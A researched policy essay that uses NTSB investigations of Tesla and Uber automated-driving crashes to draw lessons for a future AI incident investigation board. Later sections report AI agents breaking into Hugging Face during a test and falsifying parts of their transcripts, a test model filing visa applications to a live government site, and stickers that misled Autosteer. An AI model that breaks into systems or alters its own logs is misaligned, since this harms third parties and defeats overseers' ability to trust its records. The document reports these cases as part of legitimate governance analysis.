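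At the federal level, NHTSA asked for comments in late 2020 on a possible safety framework for automated driving systems. The NTSB (2021) repeated its earlier recommendations in its reply, including one to require developers to submit safety information for evaluation. The NTSB page of August 2026 still describes the safety self-assessments as voluntary and says that many contain little meaningful technical information because NHTSA does not evaluate them. Developers therefore still did not have to tell NHTSA in advance how they planned to prevent crashes, although the 2021 order required them to report crashes.

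Federal policy was also moving towards fewer requirements. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposal is reasonable for a car that no passenger is supposed to drive, but it does not address H-19-47, and it suggests that the department considered other rules more urgent.

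### A poor record by the board's own standard

The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. Of the 16 recommendations in the table, the board has closed three as unacceptable, so the share adopted can be at most 13 of 16, or 81%. If the board also closes H-17-38 and the two requests to Tesla as unacceptable, in line with its last ratings of them, the share can be at most 10 of 16, or 63%.

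This comparison is rough. The 80% figure covers decades of recommendations, many of them to airlines, railways and the Federal Aviation Administration, which have long worked with the board. It also includes small requests, such as changing a checklist. In several of the 16, the board asked NHTSA to write a new national rule, which takes years even when the agency is willing.

The board cannot compel NHTSA to act, but that only partly explains the agency's slow response to its recommendations, because NHTSA has also been late with a rule that Congress ordered. In 2022, in a separate recommendation on drunk driving, the board asked NHTSA to require alcohol detection in all new cars (H-22-22). Congress had already ordered a rule on impaired driving by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline, and according to the NTSB it expected to finish analysing comments on an early notice by November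 2026, with no date for the rule itself.

The board had more success with a smaller request, which asked California to repair crash attenuators promptly. Within six months, the state had done enough for the board to classify the recommendation as "Open, Acceptable Response". The recommendation concerned one state's maintenance crews, the fix was inexpensive, and no company risked losing a selling point.

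### How far the board caused the changes

California offers the clearest evidence that a recommendation had an effect. The state had previously left the same attenuator unrepaired, but it took the main steps within months of receiving the recommendation. The evidence for Tesla and NHTSA is more mixed.

Some changes cannot have resulted from the recommendations, because they came first. Tesla released Firmware 8 a year before the Williston report, and Uber reformed its testing before the Tempe report. NHTSA answered H-20-1 by citing draft tests for crossing traffic that it had published in November 2019, three months before the board made the recommendation. An investigation can still influence a company before the report appears. Uber ran its new software on the crash data at the board's prompting, and both companies knew that the board would publish its findings. But a death and the resulting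 publicity would have given them reason to act anyway.

It is harder to tell whether H-20-2 prompted the 2021 defect investigation. NHTSA said it opened the investigation because crashes into emergency vehicles had accumulated, and it did not credit the board. A new administration had also taken office in January 2021, seven months after the agency told the board that no investigation was warranted. The crashes and the change of administration could explain the timing without H-20-2. The board's influence is easier to see in the scope of the investigation. In its first inquiry, NHTSA had mainly examined whether Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it. In the second, it examined whether the design kept drivers attentive and whether misuse was foreseeable, which were the gaps the board had identified in the first. NHTSA had written about foreseeable misuse in its own 2016 guidance, but it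 did not apply the idea to Autopilot until after the board criticised it for failing to.

The other pressures on NHTSA and Tesla were also connected to the board's work. When the board adopted its Mountain View findings in February 2020, Consumer Reports used them the same day to call for "real, forceful action" from NHTSA. Reporters drew on the board's dockets for years, and lawyers could do the same. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida, which the board had not investigated. The verdict gave Tesla a financial reason to reconsider Autopilot, which the board's recommendations could not do.

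The recall is the most important result to which the NTSB plausibly contributed. It came more than six years after the board asked Tesla for better monitoring and limits on where Autopilot worked. Getting it took hundreds more crashes and an inquiry of over two years by a regulator with the power to order a recall. The remedy added warnings but did not restrict the roads on which drivers could use Autopilot.

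## What the investigators could see of the automated systems

In all three investigations, the NTSB worked out quite precisely how the car had moved, but it learned much less about how the software had interpreted the road. It therefore kept asking for better recorders.

Automated driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and other sensors produce raw data, which perception software turns into lane lines and labelled objects. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path, and control software operates the steering, motor and brakes. Engineers write many of the planning and control rules by hand, but perception usually depends on models trained on examples. Faults at different stages can cause the same kind of collision, so investigators need evidence from every stage.

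The table compares what the board obtained. "Unknown" means that the board's account leaves the point open.

| Evidence | Crash | What the board obtained | Who extracted or supplied it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control logs | Williston | 53 variables and 42 error messages, covering 42 hours | Tesla | Speeds only, by NHTSA |
| Control logs | Tempe | The car's motion and the system's actions for the whole trip | Uber | Motion only: the NTSB compared it with data from Volvo's modules |
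| Control logs | Mountain View | Speed, steering, pedals and Autopilot status, once a second | Tesla's tools were needed; who ran them is unknown | Partial: the standard recorder and another driver's dashcam also captured the car's motion |
| Raw sensor data | Williston | Camera images from an earlier event, none from the crash | Unknown | Nothing to check |
| Raw sensor data | Tempe | Camera video and a playback of the sensor recordings | Uber | Unknown |
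| Raw sensor data | Mountain View | No video | – | – |
| Perception outputs | Williston | Distance to any vehicle ahead; no sign of the truck | Tesla | None |
| Perception outputs | Tempe | The pedestrian's label and predicted path at each change | Uber | None |
| Perception outputs | Mountain View | Distance to the vehicle ahead; whether the car logged lane lines is unknown | As for the control logs | The dashcam showed the vehicle ahead staying in its lane |
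| Software and settings | Williston | Firmware version, warning timings and limits on use | Tesla | NHTSA tested the emergency braking on a track |
| Software and settings | Tempe | Software version and a description of the rules for labels, paths and braking | Uber | Unknown |
| Software and settings | Mountain View | Firmware version, warning timings and update history | Tesla | Unknown |
| Trained models and training data | All three | No models; for Williston, a general description of the training images | Unknown | None |

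Investigators could check a logged speed against a measured distance or data from another recorder, but they had nothing to check a label such as "bicycle" against, because it existed only in Uber's software.

According to the NTSB's docket report, NTSB investigator Ensar Becic chaired the three-member group that examined the automation at Tempe. The other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. They knew the systems, but the group had no outside specialist in machine learning to question Uber's account.

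Uber's dataset covered the car's preparation in the garage and about 39 minutes on public roads. Uber is unlikely to have fabricated it, because much of it embarrassed the company, including the record of its software mislabelling a pedestrian for five seconds. A greater risk is that Uber left out something investigators did not know to ask for.

### Where each explanation stops

For the Williston crash, the NTSB's explanation of the software goes no further than saying it was "not designed to" identify the truck. The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck. This is some evidence that it didn't, because the log did record other detections, and the NTSB reports that the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip. But those vehicles were travelling ahead of the Tesla, and the log might have looked the same if the camera had picked up the trailer and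 the software had then discarded the detection.

"Not designed to" is also hard to reconcile with how the car's emergency braking worked when the cruise control was on. It could respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too. So the trailer did not have to look like the back of a vehicle to trigger the brakes. Either the camera or the radar failed to detect it, or the software discarded their data, and the board did not establish which.

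In a blog post in June 2016, Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. If poor contrast was the cause, as this suggests, a darker trailer might have triggered the brakes. If instead the software had never learned to recognise the side of a trailer, or the radar ignored crossing traffic, the colour would have made no difference.

The NTSB linked the swerve in the Mountain View crash to "limitations" of the vision software, which did not accurately predict the path of the lane. It wrote that "an exact reason is not known".

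Tesla's engineers suggested that Autosteer either lost the lane or followed a stronger line to the left. Autosteer was supposed to display a message if it did not get adequate data from its camera or sensors, but it gave no warning as the car crossed the gore. That fits the second explanation a little better, although a very brief loss of the lane might not have triggered the message. A frame-by-frame record of the lines the software detected could have shown which happened, but the board published none.

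The board could explain the Tempe crash most fully because Uber supplied the software's labels and predicted paths as well as the car's movements. The board could show how coded rules delayed the car's response when the labels changed.

The board could not explain why the software labeled Herzberg as it did. In the NTSB's timeline, the first label comes from the radar and every later one from the lidar. The car also had 11 cameras, and the software used the forward ones to classify objects, but the timeline does not show how it classified Herzberg from their images. In the video she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so the cameras may have picked up too little in the dark. The software also gave some sensors priority over others, so it may have identified her correctly from the camera images and then overridden that result. Uber would have had to fix these two faults in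 different ways.

### Why a learned error is harder to trace

When an object's label changed, Uber's system ignored the object's earlier positions. An engineer can find the code for this rule, change it and predict much of the effect.

Engineers build a learned classifier by running a training program over a large set of labelled examples. The program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers match the labels more often. If the classifier labels a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, that label comes from the weights, not from a line of code written to produce it. A large network can have millions of weights, and most of them affect many different answers.

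To label a new object, the network combines the sensor data with its weights and gives each possible label a score. In an invented example, an object scores 0.40 for "vehicle", 0.36 for "bicycle" and 0.24 for "pedestrian", and a moment later it scores 0.37, 0.39 and 0.24. If the software picks the highest score, the label switches from "vehicle" to "bicycle", though the scores have hardly changed. An investigator who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the top scores were nearly tied or a wrong label scored far above the rest.

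A learned error may come from the training examples even when the code contains no mistake. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin demonstrated this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow, though no one had programmed it to, so it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

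The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 people with some training in machine learning. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be relying on snow. After all 27 saw which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Investigators can therefore trace some learned errors, but they need access to the model as well as its answers.

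The board's Tempe report describes the inputs and labels of Uber's classifier but not how Uber built it. If it was a learned model, as such classifiers generally were by 2018, its training examples may have included few people pushing bicycles at night, or the workers who labelled the examples may have marked a person with a bicycle only as a bicycle. The board reported no evidence for or against either possibility.

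A learned model is in one respect easier to investigate than a human driver, because investigators can run it again with the same data, version and settings and should get the same or nearly the same answer. They had no such way to find out why the driver who died in the Williston crash was not watching the road.

### Tests that would go further

The playback that Uber gave investigators showed what the system had recorded. In a true replay, investigators would feed the raw sensor data into the crash version of the software and check that it produced the same labels again. They could then change one thing at a time. At Tempe, these tests would have been useful:

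- Add a crosswalk to the software's map where Herzberg crossed. If this changed only her predicted path and left her label the same, the lack of a crosswalk could not be why the software never classified her as a pedestrian.
- Let the software remember her earlier positions, but leave everything else alone. This would show whether the coded rule was enough to cause the collision, whatever the labels were.
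- Remove the bicycle from the sensor data, or make the scene brighter, and see whether the label becomes "pedestrian".
- Switch off the lidar, radar and cameras in turn to find out which of them produced or blocked each label.

Uber's simulation could not show which of these causes mattered most, because the revised software had changed so much at once.

A scene edited for a replay may look unnatural, so the software may fail for a reason unrelated to the crash. And once the software brakes earlier in the replay than it did on the night of the crash, the recorded data no longer match the car's position, and investigators have to simulate the rest.

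The board had no video to replay from the Mountain View crash, but investigators could have tested the same model with the same software at the junction. With a driver ready to take over, they could have driven through it, then repainted the faded line or shaded the camera and tried again. This would have taken many passes. If the chance of a swerve was 2 in 15 on each pass, an estimate based on Huang's commuting log, and each pass was independent, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing no swerve in ten passes and about a 6% chance in 20.

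They would also have had to act quickly or get Tesla's help, because Tesla was replacing the old software. By March 2019, according to the NTSB, 99.8% of Tesla's US fleet had received the update that had failed to reach Huang's car.

Outsiders can run such experiments on a car they own. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, a security research group at the Chinese company Tencent, reported that it had made Autosteer follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic by putting a few small stickers on the road. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, since the driver could take over at any time. The experiment makes one of the explanations from Tesla's engineers more plausible, because Autosteer could evidently mistake a misleading mark for a lane line, but it doesn't establish what happened to Huang.

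NHTSA's track tests after the Williston crash give good independent support to the board's statement that the system was not designed for crossing traffic, since the same emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions. To find out whether the camera, the radar or the software was responsible for this limitation, NHTSA would have had to vary the trailer's colour, height and speed and record each sensor's output.

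Searching the training data requires much more from the company. Investigators could begin by counting examples such as trailers seen from the side or motorway exits with worn lines, and checking how workers had labelled them. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang described a more systematic method, which estimates how a particular prediction would have changed if a given example had been missing from training. Investigators could use it to rank examples by how much they appear to have contributed to a mistake.

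Influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a network's output, can be inaccurate for large networks, as Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). A more convincing test is to add or remove the suspect examples, retrain the network and see whether the error goes away. Because training involves chance, investigators would have to repeat the test several times. They would need the company's data and a lot of computing power, and normally only the company has both.

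### Did the board need to explain the network?

There is a good case that not knowing exactly why the perception software failed did not weaken the board's recommendations. Perception software will sometimes fail, and something else has to protect people when it does. The advice to restrict Level 2 systems, monitor drivers better and manage the risks of testing is therefore sound whether the camera in the Williston crash failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky or the radar filtered it out. A long search for the faulty weights could have delayed the reports without changing the recommendations.

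The Tempe crash supports this view. If Uber's software had tracked Herzberg's movement across the road, it might have predicted her path without settling on the right label. Uber could therefore make the system safer by changing the coded rules, even if nobody explained the classifier's mistakes.

The case for explaining the network is that its software changes. Tesla revised its vision software after the Mountain View crash, and the board wrote that it was "unknown whether these software changes would have prevented" the crash. An update could correct a fault for millions of drivers, or leave them driving with it after everyone believes the company has fixed it.

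Investigators found two swerves in the log of Huang's car, one before and one after a service centre installed new firmware on 12 March. The board did not say whether the new firmware changed how the car detected lanes.

Investigators do not always need to understand a network to judge a repair. In recommendation H-20-1, the board asked NHTSA to test cars against barriers and crossing vehicles, and a car that stops reliably in such tests has improved, however its network works. But testers have to choose the conditions, and knowing the cause of a failure helps them decide which to include. If Autosteer swerved because of low sun and worn paint together, it could pass a test on worn paint under cloud and still be dangerous in low sun.

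Retraining can also introduce new faults. When engineers change a coded rule, they can usually find the other parts of the program that depend on it. Retraining may change weights throughout a network, so a version that detects worn lane lines better may do worse in other situations. Anyone checking the repair should rerun both the situation the old version got wrong and those it handled well.

The board had enough evidence for the recommendations it made, but not enough to determine whether Tesla had fixed the software. It never asked Tesla to correct a particular fault in the vision system, and could not have told the company what to correct or how to prove the correction worked.

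### The data recovered for the Key Largo trial

A lawsuit over another Autopilot crash, which the NTSB did not investigate, produced a kind of data that the board never obtained from the crashed Teslas in its Williston and Mountain View investigations. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

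The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025. An important piece of evidence was a "collision snapshot", a file of camera video and other vehicle data from around the time of the crash. According to a Washington Post investigation published that August, the car had sent the file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data.

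The plaintiffs hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had reached its servers. It denied hiding the data on purpose, and its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy. At trial, the plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the system had detected danger ahead but had not warned McGee in time.

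The plaintiffs succeeded because they had the computer, an expert independent of Tesla, and a strong reason to doubt the company's answer. The board had less reason to press Tesla about the missing video at Mountain View, because the damage to the car may well have made it unrecoverable. Even so, after Key Largo, an investigator who is told that a car's computer holds no data should have an independent laboratory examine it and ask separately what the car had already uploaded.

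The snapshot could help show what the car had detected, but not why the software responded as it did. The plaintiffs would have needed the software to determine that, and also the training data if the fault was in a learned component.

On 1 August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The jury had found the car defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, but it did not have to identify which part of the software had failed.

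## What the cases imply for an AI investigation board

Several researchers have used these crashes to argue that other AI systems need an investigator like the NTSB. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 public reports on the Tempe crash, including documents from the board and Uber as well as in-depth news stories. He sorted the causes they described into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could find out) and cultural. He concluded that AI systems in general need event recorders, that companies should share safety data, and that expert investigators should examine failures across whole industries to learn from them, not to assign blame.

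Macrae's sources also suggest a gap in the board's work. The board documented what Uber lacked, such as a safety plan, but Macrae cites journalists, not the board, for reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible and that Uber did not always act quickly on safety concerns. This is some evidence against the claim that people speak more freely to an investigator who isn't assigning fault, although employees may have told the board the same things without the board publishing them.

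*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a recorder that securely stores a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions. Alan Winfield's group then rehearsed an accident investigation, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers interviewed the victim and witnesses and compared their accounts with the robot's log.

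The same combination worked in Tempe, where the tablet's data contradicted Vasquez's account of what she had been looking at. A recorder like Winfield's might also have settled whether the Tesla at Williston detected the trailer and discarded the detection. The recorder would not have explained why Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because a log of a trained network's decisions does not contain the reasons for them. A rehearsed investigation also can't reproduce a company's fear of being sued after a real crash.

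### Beyond the person at the wheel

According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone", the position of someone who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The paper warns of the same outcome when AI companies keep a "human in the loop" and leave that person, or the customer, responsible for what the system does.

The Tempe case supports this up to a point. The board put Vasquez first in its probable cause, and prosecutors charged her and not Uber. But the board also examined the decisions that had left her alone in the car, and it addressed every recommendation to an organisation. An AI board would need to do the same if, for example, an office worker approved an AI agent's mistaken payment without reading it. It would have to ask how many payments the worker approved in a day and how often the agent had been right before.

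The NTSB also examined the regulator and described what NHTSA had missed when it closed its first Autopilot inquiry without finding a defect. *Beyond Training* (2026) says operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. The Autopilot cases suggest a more ordinary reason, since NHTSA was unlikely to announce that its own inquiry had been too narrow, even if politics played no part.

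### Publishing the evidence

The docket has let outsiders use the board's evidence for their own purposes. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues) uses the Tempe crash to compare ways of analysing a collision. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) draws on the board's report to model who was responsible for what. Readers can also find weak points in the board's reasoning, such as its claim that the lack of a crosswalk explained the software's labels.

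Even in aviation, creating an investigative body does not guarantee that it will publish its findings. In November 2026 safety advocates complained that national agencies had published too few air accident reports to generate recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers to investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it does not specifically require them to report what they find. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to work out why its car did not brake, but the public might never have learned about the one-second pause.

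### Advice that recipients can ignore

The board could not compel NHTSA or Tesla to follow its recommendations, so when they ignored or refused them, it could only keep pressing, which it did for years. This kept the arguments in public view, and in 2022 NHTSA adopted much of the board's reasoning about foreseeable misuse.

People usually expect a regulator to act on an investigation board's findings, but NHTSA never wrote a rule for Level 2 systems after the NTSB investigated the Tesla crashes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers decide in advance which events count as incidents and report them promptly to a government agency. The agency would contain each incident and then strengthen defences against the next. One of the proposal's models is aviation, where the FAA makes rules after the NTSB investigates.

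Aviation does not always work that way either. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board found that the FAA had failed to move the helicopter route or do more to warn pilots after a very similar near miss in 2013, according to WTOP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The board's final report made 50 recommendations. Six months later, its chair pressed for action on those still open (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

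Six months is not long to address 50 recommendations, and the FAA had begun separating helicopters from airliners soon after the crash. The neglected near miss is more troubling. An AI board that depends on a regulator should expect the regulator to fail to act on some warnings, even when the two have worked together for decades.

### Slow reports

| Event | Date | Report adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
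| Williston | May 2016 | September 2017 | 16 months |
| Tempe | March 2018 | November 2019 | 20 months |
| Mountain View | March 2018 | February 2020 | 23 months |
| Ford BlueCruise crashes | February and March 2024 | March 2026 | About 25 months |
| Midair collision near Washington | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |

The board finished its report on the midair collision in half the time it took to finish the one on the Mountain View crash, although the collision killed 67 people and the report had 75 findings. The difference probably reflects the number of staff assigned as well as the difficulty of the cases. More funding might therefore shorten an AI board's investigations.

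Tesla and Uber changed their systems without waiting for the reports, so the delay mattered less to them than to others who could have learned from the crashes. A similar delay would matter more for general-purpose AI models, because a developer may replace a model several times in 20 months.

The NTSB can publish facts before it determines a cause. It released its preliminary report on the Tempe crash on 24 May 2018, 67 days after the crash, according to an Economist article in the AI Incident Database's *Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona* (2018). A drawback of publishing so soon was that the report simplified how the emergency braking worked. The NTSB can also issue recommendations early, as it did on California's crash attenuators.

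### Few cases, many near misses

The few road crashes the board investigates cannot show how often a system fails. Waiting for deaths also makes a board act late, which is the more practical problem. Before the fatal crashes, Huang's car had swerved towards the barrier it later hit at least twice, and Uber's operators had routinely encountered jaywalkers.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents. Huang's earlier swerves show why that could help, since Tesla's service record of his complaint does not mention them. A report to an investigator might have recorded them, though someone would still have had to pick it out from many others and act on it.

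### Where an AI failure is unlike a crash

A crash happens at a known place and time and leaves a wreck, so people agree that something went wrong even if they disagree about why. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps in how AI incidents are defined, monitored and reported, so an AI investigation board might first have to establish that an incident occurred.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 out of every 10,000 conversations of a certain kind. If five million people have such a conversation, about 500 get the bad advice, but each sees only one answer and may never find out that it was wrong. Doctors who treat them may not know that a chatbot was involved, and the company may never learn that anyone became ill. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users and victims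 as well as companies, which would help gather this scattered evidence.

The error would also be hard to reproduce. An investigator who repeated the conversation 1,000 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Repeating the conversation is still far easier than repeatedly driving a Tesla past a faded lane line, because a computer can do it automatically. But the test works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, along with the instructions, documents and tools it had at the time.

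Researchers would often learn more about this kind of harm from statistics than from investigating one case. They could compare groups of chatbot users, much as Cicchino compared groups of cars. A board can also study a pattern without waiting for a disaster, as the NTSB is doing with Waymo's cars and school buses.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, are more like cars in this respect because their actions often have a date and a target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website in May and August 2026. The government processed none of them. An investigator would know where to start with such an episode. But a company can keep it private much more easily than a death on a public road, and the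 public learned of this one only because Anthropic disclosed it that October.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process, which can be compared fairly closely with the crash investigations.

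METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

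OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote as they went. The investigators also received a large archive of messages between the agents and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. In one respect this was better evidence than the NTSB got from Tesla, which supplied no comparable record of how Autopilot had interpreted the lane lines at Mountain View. Written reasoning does not always reliably show why a model acted, but investigators can at least compare it with what the model did.

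The team could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. At first it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The team then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message archive.

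That was a sensible outside check, but it could not show whether every record was genuine. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of over 7% of the transcripts, and could not rule out that they had altered other logs without a trace. The Tesla crash investigators had to worry about gaps in the Carlog, but not about Autopilot editing it.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion. They caught several of its errors, expected there were others, and could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

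OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the inquiry's general scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. The NTSB does not need an invitation, and it removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for publishing without its permission. At OpenAI, the investigators needed the company's consent to publish.

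Four weeks is fast, but the agreement left out most of the work that makes a board investigation slow. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned changes would work. The NTSB spent much of its time on similar questions about design and management. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to training and assess the developer's remedies. It thinks these could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

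### Who would run the board

The Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents led members of Congress to propose official investigators. The proposal closest to the NTSB is the board in Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but it could not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

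In November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, without enforcing rules or assigning liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that it would publish its criteria for choosing cases. Published criteria would make it harder for the board to avoid an embarrassing case without explanation.

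Placing the board inside CISA is the weak point of this proposal, because the board would have to investigate its own host agency if CISA had mishandled a warning before an attack. A bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) has a similar problem. It would put an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and have the heads of government bodies choose its members. The NTSB could criticise NHTSA so bluntly partly because Congress had taken the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974.

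Congress also has to decide which incidents count. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report incidents and, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), to preserve forensic records. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of that kind. Herzberg also died during a test, so a similar exclusion for cars might have left out the Tempe crash. GovAI recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use.

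### Which powers would have helped

| Power | Problem in these cases | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to share; the NTSB already had this power | Investigators have to know what to ask for |
| Record retention | The board had no video from Mountain View, and Tesla soon replaced the software | Someone has to decide in advance what to keep |
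| Duty to supply tools and explain data | Only Tesla could read the Carlog | The company may not know why its network made an error |
| Duty to reply to recommendations | Tesla never officially answered the two requests from 2017 | The reply may be a refusal |
| Duty to fix the fault and show that the fix works | NHTSA could not find a difference in Autopilot's warnings after the recall update | A regulator has to enforce it |

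The NTSB had subpoena power but still depended on Tesla to interpret the data. An AI board would need its own specialists, like the expert the Key Largo plaintiffs hired, and the right to copy a developer's records, so that it would not have to rely on the developer's answers.

Record retention would probably add more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the Uber and Tesla crashes, stresses that companies need trustworthy traces of what their systems did. For an AI agent, these would include its instructions, its actions and the responses it received from other computers. The developer should also keep the model in a form investigators can run. OpenAI appears to have kept the main model from the Hugging Face incident, but METR could not test it.

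Keeping all records would be expensive, and conversations with chatbots often contain private information. A law could require developers to keep ordinary logs for a short period and to preserve everything relevant once they learn of a serious incident. Developers would also need to store important records away from the system that might fail, because these rules would not have recovered the missing video from Mountain View if the crash destroyed the only copy.

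If Tesla had been required to answer the board in 2017, its argument that drivers decide where Autopilot is safe could have been challenged much earlier. NHTSA's letter of June 2020 shows that even a written refusal is useful, because the agency's reasons for not checking carmakers' limits were specific enough for others to test. But the Department of Transportation already had a duty to reply, and it missed its deadline on crash data by more than two years. A deadline for AI companies would therefore need a penalty. A court or regulator could penalize a company for not replying without forcing it to accept the recommendation.
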